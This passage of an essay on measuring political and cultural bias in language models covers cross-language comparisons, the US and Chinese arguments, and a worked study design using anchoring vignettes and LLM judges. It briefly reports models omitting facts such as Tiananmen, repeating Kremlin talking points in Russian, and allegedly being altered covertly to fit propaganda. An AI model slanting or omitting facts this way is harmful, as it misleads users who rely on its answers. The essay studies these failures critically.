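The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Models praised a country's government more in the local language than in English mostly where the press was less free. The result held when Chinese or Spanish replaced English as the baseline. Countries with the freest media showed little difference or slightly less praise in the local language, even those with small languages, such as Iceland and Estonia. This is evidence against the explanation that models are just blander in languages with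 little training data. Wealth, religion or habits of politeness could still explain some of the pattern.

The models in the *Nature* study are all obsolete, but the researchers repeated their analyses with newer ones, including GPT-5.5, and reached the same conclusions. A small audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, described by the policy institute CEPA, is consistent with those conclusions. DeepSeek's answers to seven questions about the war in Ukraine were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points.

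Waight and colleagues' comparison between languages depends less on a political standard than any of the other tests. A Party official and a dissident could agree on which of two answers was more favourable to the government, even if they disagreed about which was right. The test also controls for model origin, because it compares each model's answers in one language with the same model's answers in another.

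### The two governments' arguments

The American case against Chinese models starts with who controls their developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that companies that adopt a model also adopt its developers' priorities and assumptions, and that those developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". Other companies can adapt and rename the model, so users never learn where it came from. In an earlier report, the Select Committee accused DeepSeek of covertly altering its results to fit Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.

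Chinese rules require models to uphold core socialist values, and Chinese models follow the official line more often than American ones. But models derived from them don't always give the same answers. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it acknowledged the evidence. Ozerov found that further training reduced the political lean of some Qwen models, though it sometimes returned. And if Waight and colleagues are right, banning Chinese models would not remove Beijing's influence from American ones.

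Chinese commentators object that criticism of Chinese models applies a double standard and has a political motive. China Daily's *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026), a column in the state newspaper, argues that a safety problem is no less serious in a Western model and lists incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It adds that anyone can inspect and modify an open-weight Chinese model. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) introduces a translated American report by saying that security warnings like those in the report serve to lobby for suppressing China. It contrasts these warnings with China's stated hope that the common values of all humanity will shape AI.

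The demand for equal scrutiny is fair, but the column's incidents concern hacking and security, so they have no bearing on whether Qwen leaves out Tiananmen. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen does leave it out, and also doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of Hong Kong's 2019 protests. The appeal to common values also leaves open who decides what they are. China's safety standard, which treats harming the national image as unsafe, is no more neutral than Vals AI's definition.

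### Which findings survive a change of standard?

Vals AI's test describes how answers differ between models and between languages, but which models rank best depends on which answers earn credit. If a scorer in Beijing reversed the scale to give credit for agreeing with the Chinese government, the models that Ozerov calls most pro-China would rank best. The gaps between models would stay the same size, and most models would still move towards the government's position when the language changed from English to Chinese.

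Some faults are faults under either standard. A false date or an invented event is an error once the evidence is settled. A Chinese diplomat who asked Kimi about Australia's foreign policy would also be poorly served by a paragraph on China's. Omitting a fact is a fault if the question asked for it, although an official who thinks the public shouldn't have that fact may call the omission responsible.

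These tests don't support the claim that Chinese models are biased and American ones neutral, because they look for only one government's influence. Adding a second measure doesn't necessarily fix this. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) scored 7,200 answers from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high for Chinese propaganda and for hostility to the United States. A model that repeated every position of the American government would appear unbiased on both measures.

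## How would a fair comparison be designed?

Most faults in these political tests come from decisions researchers made before any model answered, such as whose talking points to list. Suppose a research group wants to avoid such faults while studying a less charged subject. It asks whether models from the United States, China, Russia and South Korea differ in how much they defer to family authority when giving advice. The Shenzhen dilemma could be one of its questions.

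*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends six stages that the group could follow: defining the goal, validating the test, designing the experiment, running and documenting it, analysing the answers, and limiting the conclusions to what the evidence supports.

### Stating the claim first

Lin's workflow requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. Describing how a model behaves requires the least, using it as a stand-in for people requires more, and claiming that it works like a human mind requires the most. The group only wants to describe behaviour.

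The closest existing study, *AI as Respondent* (Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, 2026), tests how well models imitate people rather than comparing the models' own values. It gave GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models the texts of survey experiments on family ideals that 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States had answered, and had the models respond using the profiles of real people. A model could predict a Chinese grandfather's opinions perfectly and still give users advice that conflicts with those opinions.

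The group writes down its claim before it writes any questions. The claim is that when adults ask for advice about a conflict with their family, models from one country side with the family at least 10 percentage points more often than models from another. The group doesn't define a correct level of deference to family, so a high score is neither good nor bad.

Leitgöb and colleagues add that researchers should say which larger set of countries their sample represents. The group chose its four countries because each has several developers, so its results would not support conclusions about models from India.

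### Writing the requests

Existing tests have too few suitable questions. *GYROval* has one scenario for each combination of theme, role and value, so only four scenarios test where a model stands between obedience and autonomy when it advises someone about family.

The teams in the four countries therefore start by separately listing what family authority covers and writing requests for advice. They then agree that advice counts as deference if it tells an adult to follow a relative's wish, against the adult's own preference, because the relative wants it. Advice to move home because a parent is ill counts as care, which the judges score separately. Lin recommends naming a score after the behaviour it measures, so the teams call this one "family deference in advice" rather than "respect for parents".

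The final test has 200 requests. All four teams recognise a shared core of 120 as realistic, and each team adds 20 about local customs. The teams choose the core before any model answers. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) instead used models' answers to find prompts that work alike in ten languages, and acknowledges that this risks circular reasoning. It checked the method on simulated data, but its most realistic simulation relied on estimates from the same method. Statistics are still useful later for flagging core requests that the teams misjudged.

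Every request goes through team translation into all four languages. Each request includes the user's location, which stays the same in every language, so a request in Korean doesn't imply that the user lives in Seoul.

Each request also appears in two versions, which mention the user's options in opposite orders. In half of the requests, deferring means making a change, such as leaving a job, and in the other half it means staying put. Otherwise, a model that always advises caution could look obedient.

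Each request also has ten wordings. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 wordings for each question from the World Values Survey, and found that even capitalizing "God" sometimes changed the answers. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that choosing which wordings are acceptable is a substantive decision. Changing "my father wants me to" to "my father insists that I" makes the conflict worse, so the group can't treat the two as the same request.

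### Choosing models and recording conditions

The group starts with three models per country, each from a different company, and has to check whether any of them share an origin. Two of the Russian models in *GYROval*, T-Lite and a-vibe, have the same number of layers and the same internal width as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which suggests their developers may have adapted it.

Every model answers every request in every language, each time in a new conversation. The group records the exact version, date, system prompt, temperature, reasoning setting and access route. Lin cites a study that found large changes in GPT-4's performance between March and June 2023, so a product name isn't enough to repeat the test.

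The service used to access a model can also corrupt the data. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sent repeated requests to LLM judges through a service that at first returned a stored copy of the earlier answer 99.8% of the time. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

### Scoring the advice

The models reply in their own words, and LLM judges label each reply as siding with the family, siding with the user, or taking neither side (by proposing a compromise or leaving the choice open). Three native speakers of each language also label 300 replies each, without seeing which model wrote them, for 3,600 labels in all. The group uses the human labels to estimate each judge's errors separately for every language and, as far as the sample allows, every model.

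It also needs more than one judge. Anand shows that with a single judge, reliability can't rise above

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

however many questions the test has. Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variation between the models being scored, and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variation that arises because judges favour different models. On MT-Bench, a set of general questions for chat assistants, the limit was about 0.80 for current judges. Having a judge compare two answers side by side raised it to 0.99, but the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often, so the judge has to see each pair in both orders. Anand's judges were rating quality, and they might disagree more about deference.

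*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also found that differences between three judges were the largest source of variance in the average score on a safety test, accounting for 43.8%. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%.

The group reports refusals separately and then checks how much they could change the results. If a model refuses 10% of requests and sides with the family in 40%, it could have sided with the family in anywhere from 40% to 50% had it answered every request. If two models' ranges overlap, refusals alone could explain the gap between them.

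### Anchoring vignettes

People in Seoul and Chicago may disagree about how much deference counts as "a lot". *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed a way to correct for such differences. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate several fictional people described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. Everyone rates the same fictional people, so differences in those ratings reveal differences in how respondents use the scale.

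In 2002, King and colleagues asked people in parts of China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office. The respondents also rated how much say five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water had. The least powerful was Moses, who cannot vote and "suffers in silence", yet 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When the researchers used these ratings to correct for differences in how respondents used the scale, Mexico scored higher than China.

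King and colleagues had no independent measure of political influence, but for eyesight they had an eye chart test. People's uncorrected ratings of their own eyesight were almost the same in China and Slovakia. The corrected ratings and the eye chart test both showed worse eyesight in China.

The simplest correction replaces a respondent's own rating $y$ with its position among the ratings $z_1 < z_2 < \dots < z_J$ that the respondent gave to the $J$ vignettes. The new score is 1 if $y$ is below $z_1$, 2 if it equals $z_1$, 3 if it lies between $z_1$ and $z_2$, and so on up to $2J+1$. Suppose two models rate how much weight they and three fictional advisers give to parents' wishes, from 1 to 7:

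| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 5 | 4 |
| Adviser who ignores the parents | 3 | 1 |
| Adviser who seeks a compromise | 6 | 3 |
| Adviser who says to obey | 7 | 6 |
| Corrected score | 3 | 5 |

Model A's self-rating is higher, but the correction reverses the order because Model A rates itself below the compromising adviser and Model B rates itself above that adviser.

One of the method's two assumptions is response consistency, which means that respondents use the scale the same way for themselves as for the fictional people. This is doubtful for a language model, because developers often train it in how to describe itself. The results of *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) suggest that models can also mistake which end of a scale is high unless the prompt names both ends in words. If a model reversed every rating,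 the reversed order of the vignettes would reveal the mistake. If it reversed only its rating of itself, the correction would produce a wrong score with no warning.

The second assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the fictional cases the same way. King and colleagues considered asking people to rate the health of someone who can run 20 kilometres. In interviews, some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that only someone odd or mentally ill would want to run that far, and that this person was less healthy than someone who could run only five. Similarly, a model might see an adviser who sends a son home as strict when the case is written in English but kind when it is written in Chinese.

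Nobody appears to have published a trial of anchoring vignettes on language models. Even if both of the method's assumptions held, the vignettes would only calibrate models' self-descriptions better, and Contreras found that these self-descriptions barely match what people see in the models' replies.

The vignettes would probably be more useful for calibrating the annotators and judges. The group could translate the same ten sample replies into each language and mix them into everyone's work. If Korean annotators consistently rated a sample as less deferential than American annotators did, the group could adjust for their stricter standard. Response consistency is a more plausible assumption here, because the samples and the real replies are the same kind of text. Vignette equivalence would still depend on the translation.

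### What to cut from 960,000 answers

With twelve models, four languages, 200 requests, two orders, ten wordings and five samples of each, the group needs

$$12 \times 4 \times 200 \times 2 \times 10 \times 5 = 960{,}000$$

answers. Taking one sample of each reduces this to 192,000. Three judges would then make 576,000 judgments, so scoring could cost more than collecting the answers.

Anand and Messing both use generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores by source, to work out which cuts do the least harm. For the difference between two models in one language, a simple version gives a standard error of

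$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma_{iw}^2}{n_i n_w} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_w n_o n_r}\right)}$$

where the $n$ terms are the numbers of requests, wordings, orders and repeated samples. The first three $\sigma$ terms measure how differently models react to particular requests, to particular wordings and to combinations of the two, and $\sigma_e$ is chance. Suppose these are 20, 2, 15 and 20 percentage points.

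| Design | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 960,000 | 2.3 points |
| One sample of each | 192,000 | 2.3 points |
| One sample, two of the ten wordings per request, in rotation | 38,400 | 2.6 points |
| One sample, the same two wordings for every request | 38,400 | 3.2 points |
| One sample, ten wordings, only 40 requests | 38,400 | 4.8 points |

Removing the repeats does almost no harm. Rotating the wordings is the next best cut, because all ten still contribute to each model's average. Cutting requests does far more harm. The exact figures depend on the invented inputs, but real tests show a similar pattern for repeats. In work that *GYROval* cites, increasing the number of repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. On the knowledge test MMLU, Messing found that asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much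 error as using a pilot study to decide how to spend the same budget.

The group should run such a pilot with repeats, since it can't measure chance variation without them. It should not use the pilot to keep only the requests on which models differ most. Anand found that selecting requests this way makes models easier to tell apart, but in a study of values it would exaggerate how much the models' ordinary advice differs.

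Showing each request in only one order would halve the cost again, but any preference for the first or second option could then affect the scores. If the budget requires this cut, the group should alternate which option comes first from one request to the next.

Some of the savings should go toward testing models from more developers. With three models per country, the clearest possible difference between China and the United States is for all three models from one country to defer more than all three from the other. If the country labels were assigned at random, 2 of the 20 possible assignments would separate the models this cleanly, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10. The four countries also form six pairs, and under Holm's correction for multiple tests, which Lin suggests, the smallest of the six p-values must be no higher than 0.0083. That requires at least five independent models per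 country, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 2 in 252, or 0.0079. Twenty models with rotated wordings need 64,000 answers, a third as many as the twelve-model design with one sample of each wording.

Russia and South Korea may not have five independent developers. In that case, the group should describe the models it tested and make no claim about the country.

Lin recommends publicly registering the plan in two stages, first for validating the test and then for the main comparison. The second registration fixes the scoring rules, exclusions, 10-point threshold and six comparisons, so the group can't choose among hundreds of possible analyses after seeing the answers.

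### Which claims each check permits

Each claim below needs the first two checks as well as its own.

| Check passed | Strongest claim permitted |
|---|---|
| The score is stable across wordings, orders and repeats | Model A sided with the family in 40% of these requests in Korean |
| Judges are about equally accurate for each model | Model A deferred more than Model B on these requests in Korean |
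| The shared requests work alike in both languages, and so do the judges | Model A deferred more in Korean than in English |
| Enough independent developers per country, with a clear gap between countries | Models from one country tend to defer more than models from the other |
| People in both countries answer the same requests, and their scores are comparable with the models' | Korean models advise more like Koreans than like Americans |
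| Scores predict advice in real conversations | Model A's users get more deferential advice |

The third check requires scalar invariance. Twenty models are too few to test this properly, so the group would have to rely partly on bilingual readers. The last check matters because the values a model states when asked may not match those in its other writing, as *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) warns. None of the checks shows that a model's country of origin caused the difference.

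A test that passed every check might still be a poor measure of the family advice models give in any one country. The Korean team might write a request about who hosts the rites for dead ancestors. If the American team did not recognise the conflict, the request would stay out of the shared core. Each added country would shrink the core, until it covered little except jobs, marriage and money. Models could agree on all of those and still differ sharply over the rites. King and colleagues accept that if a concept means something completely different in each place, no method, including theirs, will make the scores comparable.

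A family counselling service in Korea should therefore give more weight to the Korean requests than to the shared core, even though it couldn't compare scores on them with scores on the Russian requests. It would need more than twenty Korean requests, because the standard error for twenty is about 8 points with the same assumptions and rotated wordings.
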